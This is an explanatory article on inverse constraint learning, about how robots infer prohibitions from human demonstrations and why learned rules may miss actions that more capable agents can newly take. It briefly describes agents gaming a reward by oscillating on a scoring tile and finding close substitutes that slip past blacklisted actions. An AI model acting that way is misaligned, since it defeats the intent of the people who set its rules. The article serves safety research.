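# Constraints learned from human behaviour and the novel actions of more capable agents

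## Prohibitions, demonstrations and the actions open to an agent

A machine can learn what it must not do by watching what people avoid doing. Suppose a household robot spends some months watching the adults in a family cook. They often carry a pan of hot oil from the hob to the far end of the worktop to cool. When a small child stands in between, they wait or walk round the other side of the table. They never carry the pan past her, although that would be the shortest way. The robot infers that it must never carry a pan of hot oil past a child. The family then installs a motorised magnet under the worktop, which lets the robot slide a steel pan along it without touching the pan. The robot's observations don't settle whether it may slide the pan past the child when she is standing at the worktop, because nobody in the house could move a pan this way before, so nobody had the chance to refrain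 from it.

Inverse constraint learning (ICL) means inferring such prohibitions from behaviour that respects them. A constraint limits which states or actions are allowed, whatever reward they would bring. The demonstrators are the people, or other experts, whose behaviour the learner observes. The magnet makes the robot a more capable agent than its demonstrators because it lets the robot do something they could not.

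In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) imagine similar cases. In one, a robot carries a hot drink past a person or a dog. In another, a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught round the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot's arm can follow a collision-free path and still drag the pitcher off the table, so a rule about what the arm may touch would not prevent the accident. These are thought experiments, and they show only that a robot can follow such a rule and still do the damage. Tsai and colleagues add that greater capability can expose a robot to more kinds of hazard without any proof that its safeguards cover them.

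### The constrained Markov decision process

Most work on learned prohibitions uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. A state describes the situation at one moment, which here means where the pan, the robot and the child are, and how hot the oil is. An action is something the agent can do in a state. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The reward is a number that measures how well a single step serves the task. The states, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

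A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, which measures how far a step offends against a prohibition, and a limit on that cost. The agent should collect as much reward as it can expect to, while its expected cost stays under the limit. In symbols, and leaving out a term for randomness that Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, include, the problem is:

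maximise over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to: E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε

Here π is the policy, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at time t, r is the reward, c is the cost and ε is the limit. E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less.

If an errand has cost 1 when the robot carries hot oil past the child and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, then an ε of 0.05 allows the robot to carry oil past her on one errand in twenty. Liu and colleagues call this a soft constraint because it tolerates very costly steps as long as they are rare enough. If costs are never negative and ε is 0, the constraint is hard and the robot may never carry oil past her. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026)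 write the hard constraint directly as c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 0 at every step, with probability 1. A designer would presumably want the hard version for children and hot oil.

A constraint also differs from a fixed penalty. If the robot merely lost ten points for passing the child, an errand worth eleven points would justify doing it. Algorithms do use penalties, but they adjust them during training. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that trains the agent on the reward r − λc, where c measures violation and λ sets the size of the penalty. After each round, the algorithm raises λ if the expected violation exceeded the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the expected violation was under the limit. The aim is to keep expected violation within the limit, however much reward the agent could gain by exceeding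 it.

One further quantity shows where the magnet causes trouble. The occupancy measure of a policy, written ρ(s, a), records how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Up to a constant factor, the expected cost of a policy is the sum of ρ(s, a) × c(s, a) over all state-action pairs. The adults in the kitchen never slide a pan by magnet, so their occupancy of that pair is zero, and their total is the same whether its cost is zero or a million. But the robot can slide the pan this way, so the cost function must include a value for that pair.

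### Blacklists and whitelists as defaults

Blacklists and whitelists are two simple ways to fill in such a value. A blacklist allows everything except what it names or describes as forbidden, so an unfamiliar action gets a cost of zero. A whitelist forbids everything except what it names or describes as allowed, so an unfamiliar action counts as a violation. The robot may therefore use the magnet under a blacklist until someone objects, but under a whitelist it needs approval first.

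The same choice arises in computer security. In a 1975 tutorial on protecting information in computers, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems refuse access unless it is explicitly permitted, a principle they credited to E. Glaser. They argued that the designer of any large system will think too little about some items and make mistakes. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to lock out somebody who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to let in somebody who shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Similarly, if the kitchen robot's whitelist lacks some harmless act, the family soon sees the robot standing idle, but a gap in its blacklist may go unnoticed until the robot spills the oil.

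The 2015 *Guide to Application Whitelisting* from NIST, the US standards institute, draws the same contrast between antivirus software, which blocks known bad programs and permits the rest, and whitelisting software, which permits known good programs and blocks the rest. (Newer usage prefers "allowlist", as in NIST's glossary entry for *application allowlisting*.) Whitelisting can block software that has just received a security update, because the updated version can look like unknown software. NIST therefore recommends whitelisting most strongly for high-risk settings where security outweighs unrestricted use. The guide also describes graylists, which hold items not yet established as harmless or malicious. The whitelisting software may prompt the user or alert an administrator before running these items.

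The comparison with computers only partly holds, because stopping a robot may be unsafe, whereas refusing access to a file is usually safe. As Tsai and colleagues point out, a robot that abandons a request while holding a full container still has to put the container down somewhere. A whitelist that blocked an unfamiliar movement halfway through an errand could leave the robot holding the pan beside the child.

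What a list covers also depends on how it describes its entries. *LEASH* (2026), a safety method for robots directed by an AI planner, includes a written rule against transporting open containers of liquid over objects that moisture would damage. This blacklist entry covers any means of transport, including a magnet, whereas a rule about what the gripper holds would not. The *LEASH* rules also require the planner to withhold a questionable action when essential safety evidence is missing, so a largely prohibitive list can contain a cautious default for doubtful cases.

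Learned constraints can be either blacklists or whitelists. Kim and colleagues complain that earlier inverse constraint learning methods often forbade everything the demonstrator had not done, which in practice is a whitelist. The worry about learned blacklists therefore applies to methods that allow some actions the demonstrator did not take.

### Why learn prohibitions at all?

If so much depends on the wording, one might prefer to write the rules by hand, and this works well for some rules. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) notes that physical safety in robotics has a concise formal definition, avoiding a set of unsafe physical states, and that decades of successful engineering rest on it. An engineer can write down a limit on the force in a joint or a minimum distance from a wall.

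Common-sense rules are harder to specify. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of a robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, leaves a blanket on a space heater, or mixes bleach with ammonia when asked to clean the kitchen. The geometry of a blueberry does not show that it is dangerous to an infant. Sinha and colleagues judge it infeasible to list all such constraints and call for methods that learn them from data. Even a single rule may be hard to state. Liu and colleagues use the example of the distance a driver keeps when merging on a motorway, which shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows in bad weather. Few drivers could state the function they follow.

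People also forget to mention rules they consider obvious. Kim and colleagues give the example of asking a friend to make toast in your kitchen. You would not think to tell the friend not to break the plates, and you would probably not think to tell a robot either. The same rule applies when making a sandwich or clearing the table, so a robot that learned it during one task could use it in the others. This is an advantage over copying, because a robot that only imitates how people make toast learns nothing about clearing tables.

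The methods usually start from a nominal reward, which is the goal that the learner assumes the demonstrator was pursuing before any constraint is added. They then treat rewarding actions that the demonstrator passed up as probably forbidden. This inference is reasonably sound in the kitchen example because the adults could have walked past the child, would have saved time by doing so, and knew that hot oil burns. If any of these conditions were missing, their detour, or the absence of one, would be much weaker evidence about the constraint.

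### Three ways to exceed a demonstrator

A robot may do the same things as people, only faster or with less effort. It might carry the pan while running, or make forty trips where a tired adult would make one. This changes the actions' effects or the effort they take, and so changes the reasons for doing or avoiding them. People may never have needed a rule against some tedious act, because the tedium deterred them.

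Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, measured how large such a difference can be. Their demonstrators steered a robotic arm with a joystick that moved one axis at a time. A policy that copied them took 100 seconds to pick up an object, while a policy that learned only how close each state was to the goal, and could move all axes together, took 12 seconds. The experiment involved no prohibitions, but Li and colleagues list hardware safety among the reasons for restricting demonstrators. This makes prohibitions harder to learn from demonstrations, because a demonstrator's restricted behaviour may reflect a precaution as well as a limit on ability. For example, an adult carrying hot oil may walk slowly because of her legs or because of the oil. A robot that attributes all slowness to physical limits will discard the precaution of carrying hot oil slowly.

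An agent may also have new action channels, such as the magnet, which are means of affecting the world that its demonstrators lack. Li and colleagues formalise this by having the demonstrator choose, in each state s, from a set Aᴱ(s) contained in the agent's larger set A. In one of their tests, the demonstrator could move through a grid in four directions and the agent in eight. The demonstrator went along the top row and down the right-hand column, but the agent learned to cut diagonally across the grid. In a maze where demonstrators could use only a tenth of the full range of acceleration, every action the trained agent chose lay outside the demonstrators' range, and it reached the goal every time. (In ordinary speech, this agent merely did the same thing faster, so the boundary between speed and new channels is not sharp.) These results come from small simulated tasks, but nothing in them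 suggests that an agent will leave its extra abilities unused when they help.

Finally, an agent can think of plans that did not occur to the demonstrators, even without new equipment. The robot might carry the oil cold and heat it at the other end of the worktop. It might lure the child out of the kitchen with a toy and shut the door. Any adult could have done either. In the decision process, the states, the actions and their effects are the same as before, and only the search over policies has improved. Carrying the oil cold is better than what the family did, and shutting the child out may be worse, so a rule that blocked every new plan would also block improvements.

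### Three suspected failures

Critics of learned blacklists suspect that an agent will find close substitutes for what the list forbids. If the robot has learned not to carry a pan of hot oil past a child, it may pour the oil into a jug and carry the jug. The article *Nearest unblocked strategy* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, predicts that such substitutes will reappear whenever an agent gains more options. Whether this happens in the kitchen depends on what the robot learned. A constraint on the distance between hot oil and children would cover the jug, but the adults' behaviour is compatible with both that constraint and the narrower one about pans.

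A prohibition learned from agents with human bodies may also fail to carry over to other means of acting, even when the agent is not trying to get around it. The robot may use the magnet simply because it is quick, and a constraint that measures what the gripper holds will assign no penalty. Liu and colleagues state, however, that learned constraints can generalise across environments. That is encouraging, but a constraint that works in another kitchen may still fail when the robot gains another way to move the pan.

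The remaining concern is harms that nobody had occasion to avoid. Suppose the child's grandfather, who has a pacemaker, leans on the worktop while the magnet is running. A strong magnetic field can disturb a pacemaker. The adults produce no significant magnetic field themselves, so they have never had to keep one away from him, and a record of everything they did in that kitchen would not show this precaution. A broader reading of the rule about oil does not help, since the danger has nothing to do with oil. The robot could still know about the danger from another source, such as a medical leaflet or the text on which its planner was trained, but it could not have learned about it by watching the family cook.

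## How a learner infers a prohibition from what people do

Couriers carry parcels from the gate of a hospital site to its pharmacy. A courier can cut across a flower bed in 4 minutes, follow the path in 6, or detour through a ward in 20. The hospital forbids couriers to cross the flower bed or enter the ward. A delivery robot that will take over the job has a map showing these times, but nobody has told it either rule. For a month it watches every courier take the path.

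Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way to compute a rule from observations like these. They use the nominal reward, which here is minus the number of minutes, to work out what people would do if there were no rules. They then look for the rule that best explains why people did something else.

### Maximum-likelihood constraint inference

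The calculation needs a model of how people choose. Scobee and Sastry use the maximum entropy model, in which people usually pick good routes and occasionally pick worse ones. A trajectory is a complete run of states and actions from start to finish. The probability of a trajectory ξ is proportional to the exponential of its total reward R(ξ):

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over every trajectory the person could take, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is exact only when the outcome of each action is certain. For the couriers, each extra minute divides a route's probability by about 2.7.

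| Route | Minutes | exp(−minutes) | Probability with no bans | Probability with the flower bed banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower bed | 4 | 0.0183 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Path | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.12 | 0.9999992 |
| Ward | 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000008 |

With no rules, the model predicts that 88 couriers in 100 will cross the flower bed, yet none of them does. A ban can explain this because it takes routes out of Z. If C is a set of forbidden state-action pairs, the probability of seeing N particular trips is:

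P(ξ₁, …, ξ_N | C) = exp(R(ξ₁)) × … × exp(R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ

This holds as long as none of the trips breaks C; if one does, the probability is zero. The top of the fraction is the same for every C, so the learner can raise the probability only by making Z(C) smaller. It should therefore choose the ban that removes the most probability without ruling out any route that somebody took. Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate bans as equally plausible beforehand, so the ban that makes the behaviour most probable is also the most probable ban.

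Banning the flower bed raises the probability of the path from about 0.12 to nearly 1. Banning the ward as well raises it by less than one part in a million.

Each candidate ban forbids a single state, action or feature, where a feature is a property that a step may have, such as treading on soil. For each candidate, the algorithm calculates what share of the predicted trajectories would violate it at some point. It discards any candidate that a demonstration violates, adds the remaining one with the largest share, and repeats the calculation with that ban in force. This greedy search can miss the best combination, but two bans found this way provably remove at least three quarters of the probability that the best pair would remove. For longer lists, the guaranteed share never falls below about 63 per cent.

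The algorithm stops adding bans when the next one would reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence by no more than a fixed threshold, which Scobee and Sastry set at 0.1 in their experiments. The divergence measures how badly the predicted mix of trajectories fits the observed mix, and is 0 for a perfect fit. When everybody takes the same route, it equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives that route. In the courier example, it starts at 2.13, and banning the flower bed brings it below 0.000001. Banning the ward as well would reduce it by less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold, so the robot never learns that ban.

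The strength of the evidence for a rule depends on how strongly the reward would have drawn people to the forbidden route. The size of the harm does not enter the formula, even though the hospital presumably cares more about its patients than about its flowers. Couriers would avoid a 20-minute detour through the ward whether or not anyone forbade it, so their avoiding it is almost no evidence of a rule. The learned constraints would therefore not stop a robot that could get through the ward in three minutes.

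The answer also depends on how much the learner thinks couriers care about time. The full model multiplies the reward by a number β, where 0 means that people choose at random and a very large value means that they always choose the best route. The table uses β = 1. With β = 0.1, the predicted share of couriers going through the ward is about one in ten. Once the learner has banned the flower bed, banning the ward reduces the divergence by 0.22, which passes the threshold, so the learner would forbid the ward. It would also forbid a harmless 20-minute walk through the gardens for the same reason. It would do so after watching a single trip, because this stopping rule does not depend on the number of trips. Scobee and Sastry found that false bans became more common when they had fewer demonstrations or lowered the threshold.

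### What the method missed in its own tests

Scobee and Sastry's first experiment contains a real case like the ward. A simulated agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right corner, and shorter journeys earned more reward. The true rules included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly found constraints on a feature, an action and states, but it missed this ban. An agent heading right along the bottom has almost no reason to move up and left, so the ban wasn't needed to explain why the demonstrations lacked such moves.

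The second experiment used recordings of 16 volunteers who walked round an obstacle on the floor. It modelled the floor as a grid of one-foot cells and took the nominal reward from earlier recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle but did not mark every blocked cell, because the cells it did mark already made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three free cells. With a lower threshold, it might have marked the rest of the obstacle, at the risk of banning more free cells.

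The unmarked cells have little effect on predictions of where people walk, but they matter more if someone gives the constraint to a machine that can reach them from another side.

Two assumptions limit what the method can find, even where people have a reason to break a rule. It assumes that every demonstration obeys the rule, so if one courier steps across the flower bed once, that ban is removed from the list of candidates. It also treats what people may not do and what they cannot do as the same kind of constraint. Scobee and Sastry describe a general model of a car that allows speeds of 500 km/h and accelerations of 12 m/s². A particular driver stays below 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and below 4 m/s² because the engine is too weak for more. The method counts both limits as constraints. A car with a stronger engine should keep the first and can drop the second, but the method's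 output does not distinguish between them.

### The ban on everything nobody did

The algorithm considers only small bans and adds them one at a time. If it could forbid any combination of states and actions, each ban on something nobody did would reduce Z without making any demonstration impossible. Scobee and Sastry point out that the best-fitting constraint would then always be the most restrictive one, which forbids every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations. If all the couriers happened to keep to the right-hand side of the path, an unrestricted learner would forbid the left-hand side.

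In the courier example, forbidding everything except the path raises the path's probability from 0.9999992 to exactly 1. Judged on likelihood alone, this whitelist is better, though no practical test could detect the difference.

Designers can block this solution in several ways. They can limit the learner to a library of plausible constraints, or they can add bans one at a time and stop early, as Scobee and Sastry do. They can also charge for size. In their survey, Liu and colleagues write this version as:

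maximise over C: log P(trajectories that C rules out) − α|C|

|C| is the size of the constraint, and α is the penalty per unit of size. The constraint must still leave every demonstration possible. If each banned route counts as one unit, banning the ward raises the first term by about 0.0000001. Any larger α leaves the ward open, and an α of zero closes it. The robot has watched the same couriers in both cases, so whether it learns a blacklist or a whitelist depends on the α that someone chose to avoid overfitting.

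The inferred prohibition also depends on how the designer counts bans. One natural measure, which Scobee and Sastry propose, is the number of minimal bans in the set. A ban on a ward of 200 grid cells then counts as 200. If the designer gives the learner a feature for clinical areas, a ban on that feature counts as one, and it covers wards that no courier has ever seen.

Liu and colleagues defend small constraints with a picture of a grid in which a demonstrator detours round the middle row. A ban on the middle row explains the detour. They call bans on the top and bottom rows less significant because those bans explain nothing and hardly influence behaviour. This reasoning is sound if the aim is to describe the demonstrator, but weaker if the aim is to control an agent with other plans, since the robot may need a rule that never influenced the couriers.

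Researchers have not settled on how to interpret places that no expert visits in the data. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reason that such places must be unsafe. They also describe the field's goal as finding the least restrictive constraint that explains the experts' behaviour. On the hospital site, the ward would be off limits under the first principle but not under the second.

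### Replacing the list with a neural network

Searching through bans one at a time works on a small grid but is impractical for a robot whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of bans with a neural network that gives every state-action pair a score ζ(s, a) between 0 and 1, where near 0 means forbidden and near 1 means allowed. A trajectory's score is the product of the scores of its steps, so one forbidden step brings the whole product close to 0.

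Training alternates between two stages. A policy first learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current scores. The program then compares this policy's trajectories with the demonstrations and changes the network's weights θ in the direction:

(average of ∇ log ζ over demonstrated trajectories) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the policy's trajectories)

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in θ that would raise the score fastest. The first term raises scores where people went, and the second lowers them where the policy went. Early in training, the courier policy crosses the flower bed, so the flower bed's score falls. When the policy behaves as people do, the two terms cancel. A further term rewards high scores in general, which discourages needless bans.

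In one test by Anwar and colleagues, an agent on a rectangular track earned 3 points whenever it drove onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. The designers wanted it to drive laps, but an agent without constraints moved back and forth on one tile and collected more points than the expert, who drove laps. An agent that learned constraints from the expert's laps drove as well as the expert. The expert could have earned more by exploiting the tile, so the choice to keep driving was strong evidence of a rule.

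The network also scores pairs that neither the people nor the policy visited. Neither the comparison nor the term against needless bans includes these pairs, so their scores depend on how the network extrapolates. A policy that followed the courier model with the flower bed banned would enter the ward about once in a million trips, so a few thousand simulated trips would probably include no visits to it. In practice, the policy may have strayed further early in training and may be more random, so some places that people never visited do receive low scores.

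Comparing people's behaviour with the policy's can also produce too many prohibitions. Anwar and colleagues trained two simpler systems to tell expert behaviour from the policy's, then tested the learned constraints on other simulated robots. The constraints from both systems prevented every violation, but the robots earned less reward than a robot that ignored the constraints, even though a violation ended that robot's run. The researchers conclude that the two systems had forbidden too much. Zero violations therefore do not show that a learned constraint is correct.

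One difficulty is that a forbidden trip contains many permitted steps. A courier who crosses the flower bed still starts at the gate and ends at the pharmacy, as everyone else does. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) addresses this by treating demonstrated states as safe and leaving the states on higher-reward trajectories unlabelled, because some are safe and some are not. The method then picks out unlabelled states that are reliably unsafe and trains the classifier on those and the demonstrated states. States outside these two sets remain unlabelled.

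A distribution can express this lack of evidence better than a single score. Liu, Luo and colleagues give each state-action pair a Beta distribution over scores from 0 to 1. A narrow peak near 0 means the action is almost certainly forbidden, while a wide curve means there is too little data to tell. Someone still has to decide what the robot does in the second case.

Their tests measure how often a trained policy breaks the true constraint and how much reward it earns before doing so. If the policy never goes near a place, such as the ward, a mistake about that place changes neither number, so the tests would not reveal it.

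### A game between two players

Kim and colleagues treat constraint learning as a game between two parts of a program. The policy player tries to earn reward without breaking the current constraint. The constraint player then picks the constraint that the policy breaks most heavily in comparison with the expert:

maximise over c: J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)

J(π, c) is the expected total cost of the policy π under the constraint c, and π_E is the expert's policy. The policy player's cost may not exceed the expert's, J(π_E, c), so it only has to be as safe as the expert. If the true constraint is among those the constraint player may choose, then after enough rounds at least one constraint in the sequence yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint at most slightly more than the expert does.

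This guarantee covers behaviour on the task at hand and can hold even if the learned constraint differs from the true one. Kim and colleagues say that the learner has no clear way to choose between two constraints that differ only where the expert never goes.

On a single task, the game tends towards the whitelist. Training usually adds some randomness to the policy, so the policy has a small chance of visiting every reachable place. The constraint player scores higher by forbidding each of these places that the expert avoided, so it tends to forbid them all. The delivery robot would be barred from the gardens as well as the ward.

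Kim and colleagues tested a remedy in a simulated maze. A four-legged robot could walk through the walls but received a penalty of 1 for every step it spent inside one. The expert avoided the walls in all ten tasks, each of which had its goal in a cell of the right-hand column. A network that learned from one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and combining the ten maps also failed, both by averaging them and by taking the highest value in each cell. When one constraint had to fit all ten tasks, the network approximately recovered the walls.

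More tasks help because they give people reasons to be in more places. If somebody walks through a cell on the way to any goal, the cell cannot be a wall. New tasks can also supply evidence for a ban. Suppose couriers have to carry parcels between offices on opposite sides of the ward. Going through the ward takes 2 minutes and walking round it takes 6. Under the model, 98 in 100 couriers would go through if there were no rules, so if they all walk round, the learner infers the ban at once.

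*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations to learn constraints accurately. A learner that could choose which errands to watch should ask to see the one between the two offices, but it would first need some reason to think the ward might be off limits.

### Hard constraints and penalties when the reward changes

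The couriers' behaviour also fits a simple penalty. If crossing the flower bed reduces the reward by as much as 3 extra minutes of travel would, the crossing counts as 7 minutes and the 6-minute path is better. As long as the times stay the same, a robot with this penalty takes the same route as a robot with a hard ban.

Roadworks then lengthen the path to 8 minutes. The penalised robot now crosses the flower bed, because 7 is less than 8, but the robot with the hard ban keeps to the path. Liu and colleagues use a shortest-path example of the same form to argue that constraints and penalties generalise differently.

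Hard constraints work better when the learner has found all the rules that matter, but they can push an agent towards something worse when the learner has missed one. If the roadworks close the path altogether and a robot still has to deliver, the robot that only incurs a penalty for crossing the flower bed will cross it. The robot that is banned from crossing it will go through the ward instead, because it never learned to avoid the ward.

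The two approaches differ less in practice than in principle. Anwar and colleagues aim for hard constraints, but their network's scores never reach exactly 1, so a budget of zero would leave no permissible policy. They allow a very small budget instead. Kim and colleagues' algorithm uses an adjustable penalty with a separate weight for each task, so a weight that suits one reward does not carry over to another. One could also learn a penalty first and convert it into a constraint later. Liu and colleagues doubt that this would be any easier, because finding the right weight amounts to solving the original constrained problem.

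### Learning without unsafe data

Methods that compare people with a trained policy need to find out what behaviour the reward would lead to. Many let the policy explore, so it may break the unknown rules while it learns. This is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on a hospital site. Some newer methods use fixed recordings instead, but they typically need recordings of unsafe or doubtful behaviour as well as good behaviour.

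CF-KKT, a 2026 method from Zhang and colleagues, avoids both. It uses only demonstrations that respect the constraint. It first uses the recorded steps to fit a model of how the robot moves. It then takes short stretches of the demonstrations, adds random noise to the actions, and uses the model to predict what would have happened. It keeps the variations whose predicted reward, including an estimate of the reward still to come, is higher than that of the expert's own actions, and trains a network to score them as forbidden. No robot has to carry out these variations, which are called counterfactuals.

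If the expert's behaviour is the best that the rules allow, any variation that earns more must break a rule at some point. Otherwise, the expert could have followed that variation, continued as well as possible, and done better. Zhang and colleagues do not expect the expert's behaviour to be exactly the best allowed, and they use the result as a guide to which variations to select.

The method also learns from the demonstrations themselves, using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints. Roughly, if a small change to the expert's actions would have earned more reward, the expert must have been at the boundary of a constraint. Places where the expert seems to hold back therefore help to locate that boundary.

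In five simulated robot tasks, CF-KKT reduced the average number of violations by 35 to 97 per cent compared with an earlier method called ICSDICE. It used 50,000 recorded expert steps, while ICSDICE used the same steps and 200,000 more from weaker policies that might break the rules. On three of the tasks, the gain in safety came with lower reward. In the BlockedAnt task, the robot still broke the constraint in about 15 of every 1,000 steps, down from 82.

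Zhang and colleagues also compared the learned constraints with the true obstacles in four small mazes. They divided the area shared by the predicted and true unsafe regions by the total area the two regions covered. CF-KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. Because they marked each method's highest-scoring 15 per cent of positions as unsafe, the comparison shows which method ranks positions better, but not how much unfamiliar ground each would close off with its own threshold.

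A separate version of the method assumes that the designer already knows the form of the constraint and lacks only one number, such as how far back a robot may go. One demonstration was enough to estimate the limit for a simulated running robot as −2.98, when the true value was −3. For the BlockedAnt robot, the estimate was −2.05, and the true value was also −3. Once the learner has the number, it can classify every position as allowed or forbidden, including those that nobody came near, but nearly all of these classifications come from the assumed form of the constraint.

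Without such a form, CF-KKT learns about forbidden places from variations that stay close to the demonstrations and would have earned more reward. A route through the ward is far from the demonstrated path and much slower, so CF-KKT cannot learn in this way that the ward is forbidden. Zhang and colleagues list the movement model's accuracy away from the demonstrations as a limitation. This is a bigger problem for the magnet in the kitchen, because a model fitted to the family's movements has no data for predicting what the magnet would do.

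## What demonstrations cannot settle about actions nobody took

The kitchen robot could use a perfect model of the magnet to predict how fast the pan would slide and whether the oil would spill over the rim, but not whether the family would object to a pan sliding past the child.

The hospital delivery robot faces the same problem if it is given a drone that can fly a parcel from the gate to the pharmacy in one minute. The couriers it watched had no drone, so their behaviour doesn't show whether flying one is allowed. The site has a helipad, so there may well be a rule about flying, but nobody has told the robot about it.

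### Why any cost fits the data

We can treat each route as a single action and compare two rule books that both ban the flower bed but differ on whether they allow drones.

| Route | Share of the couriers' trips | Cost if drones are allowed | Cost if drones are banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower bed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The couriers' expected cost is found by multiplying each route's share by its cost and adding the results. It is 0 under both rule books. As with the magnet, the drone's cost does not affect the total, because the couriers never flew.

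The couriers never crossed the flower bed either, but the learner could infer that crossing was banned because it would have saved them time. The learner cannot infer a drone ban this way, because none of the routes the couriers could choose involved a drone. Any mixture of those routes therefore breaks both rule books equally often (crossing the bed on half the trips gives 0.5 violations per trip under either). Both rule books leave the couriers with the same permitted routes and the same best route, so both predict the same behaviour.

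The inference methods described so far cannot determine from demonstrations whether an action that no demonstrator could take should be banned. Such an action does not appear in Z, the sum over everything a person could do, so banning it cannot make Z smaller. In the two-player game, its cost does not affect J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) as long as the policy player has only the demonstrators' options. Watching more couriers, or watching them for longer, would not change this.

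### How many experts a complete answer would take

Kim and colleagues work out what a learner needs to determine the cost of every state-action pair. They treat each policy's occupancy measure as a point in a space with one dimension per pair. Policies that exactly use up the permitted cost lie on a flat surface in this space, and the costs give the direction perpendicular to it. Two points determine a line in two dimensions and three determine a plane in three dimensions, so d independent points determine such a surface in d dimensions. Their lemma therefore requires as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs.

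For ten states and four actions, that makes 40 expert policies. None can be a mixture of the others. Each must earn as much reward as the constraint allows on its own task, and the expert must have been able to earn more by breaking it. The couriers' behaviour would not meet this last condition as evidence about the ward, because going through the ward would have gained them nothing.

Now suppose a machine can take two further actions in every state. There are 60 pairs, so the lemma asks for 60 expert policies, and people cannot supply any that use the new actions. The costs c have to satisfy one equation for each successive pair of experts:

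(ρ₁ − ρ₂) · c = 0, (ρ₂ − ρ₃) · c = 0, and so on

Here ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the experts' occupancy measures, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If all the experts are human, the 20 entries for the new actions are 0 in every occupancy measure, and so in every difference. Each equation therefore multiplies the 20 matching costs by 0, so those costs can take any value. More human experts would only add equations with zeros in the same places. The learner would need experts who used the new actions and already kept to the right rules.

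Kim and colleagues call these conditions strong. They argue that a robot rarely needs the cost of every pair, because its rewards will lead it to use only some of them. That is reasonable for a robot that gets around the site as the couriers do, but a robot with a drone has strong reason to fly, and the cost of flying is one of those missing.

### Mistakes about what people could do

So far the learner's model of the couriers has excluded the drone, which they did not have. Suppose instead that its designers give it a single map of the site, made for the robot, which lists the one-minute flight among the available routes. The maximum entropy model now predicts that about 95 couriers in 100 will fly, but none does. Banning the flight reduces the KL divergence from 5.06 to 2.13, more than any other ban would, so the learner bans the drone before the flower bed, treating the couriers' lack of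 equipment as obedience to a rule.

If the designers leave the flight off the map, the learner cannot infer a ban on it, and a robot that is barred only from blacklisted actions is free to take off. The couriers' behaviour is the same whether or not the map includes the flight.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) makes this dependence explicit. Like CF-KKT, its method assumes that any trajectory that scores better than the demonstrator's on the task's objective must break some unknown rule. But such a trajectory counts as evidence only if it respects the rules the learner already knows, which include how actions change the state and what controls the demonstrator had. Whoever specifies those controls has therefore determined, before any courier sets out, what the learner will conclude about the drone.

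A more careful learner could allow for the possibility that the couriers had no drones. Suppose it starts with even odds that they had drones and, independently, even odds that drones were banned. That makes four equally likely possibilities. After watching everyone walk, the learner can all but rule out that the couriers had drones and were free to use them. The other three possibilities explain the walking equally well, and two of them include a ban. The probability of a ban therefore rises from a half to two thirds after a trip or two, and watching more trips doesn't change it. Asking one courier whether they have drones would be more useful than another year of watching. If the answer is no, the probability of a ban returns to a half.

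The ward is different because the couriers could have walked through it but had no reason to, so the learner never inferred the ban on entering it. The missing ban made no difference while everyone went on foot. Suppose the robot now gets a motorised cart and a pass that opens the ward's service doors, so it can cross the ward in two minutes, while the path still takes six. A robot that minimises time and knows only about the flower bed ban will drive through the ward on every trip.

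The designers might try to repair this by modelling the couriers as if they could make the trip in the cart's two minutes. The learner would then infer the ban immediately, just as it would from seeing errands between offices on opposite sides of the ward. The inference would be correct, but it would depend on the false premise that the couriers had carts. By the same reasoning, the learner would forbid a harmless service corridor that only the cart's pass can open.

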